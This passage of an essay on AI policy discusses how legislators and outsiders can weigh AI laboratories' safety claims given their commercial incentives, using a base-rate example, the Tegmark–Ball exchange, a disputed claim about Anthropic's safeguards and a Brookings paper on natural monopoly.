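Suppose a laboratory says that its unreleased model is so dangerous that the government should restrict all models like it. Beforehand, outsiders thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous. A neutral tester would raise the alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the chance to 69%. A laboratory that would gain from the restriction might raise the alarm about the same 90% of dangerous models but 60% of safe ones, so its warning would raise the chance to only 27%. For the same reason,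 a laboratory's claim that its model is safe is weaker evidence when the laboratory wants to sell the model.

The laboratory's motive would matter much less if it let outsiders repeat its tests. Tegmark wants companies to present their evidence to independent experts who "don't have money on the line". Independent review also guards against honest mistakes. Ball doubted that a leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did.

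A company can also use safety to justify treating competitors badly. Ball thinks Anthropic did this with safeguards that made Fable's answers worse in some cases, and he warns that presenting anti-competitive measures as safety weakens the case for letting laboratories coordinate a slowdown. He was about to join Anthropic's main rival when he said this, and Anthropic knows better than anyone why it added the safeguards. Outsiders therefore have reason to be cautious about both his account and Anthropic's until someone independent has examined the safeguards.

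Evidence is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the people who paid for it. Vipra and Korinek published their warning about natural monopoly through the Brookings Institution, which disclosed that its donors included Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The paper suggested that governments might have to regulate the makers of the most advanced models like public utilities, which those donors would hardly have wanted.

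Legislators can also fairly treat a company's self-interest as evidence when they judge details that the case for safety leaves open. Knowing that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't settle whether reporting duties should start at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or whether existing models should be exempt. If a company proposes a ban or a cap and every such choice suits it, legislators have good reason to ask who else would accept the same terms.
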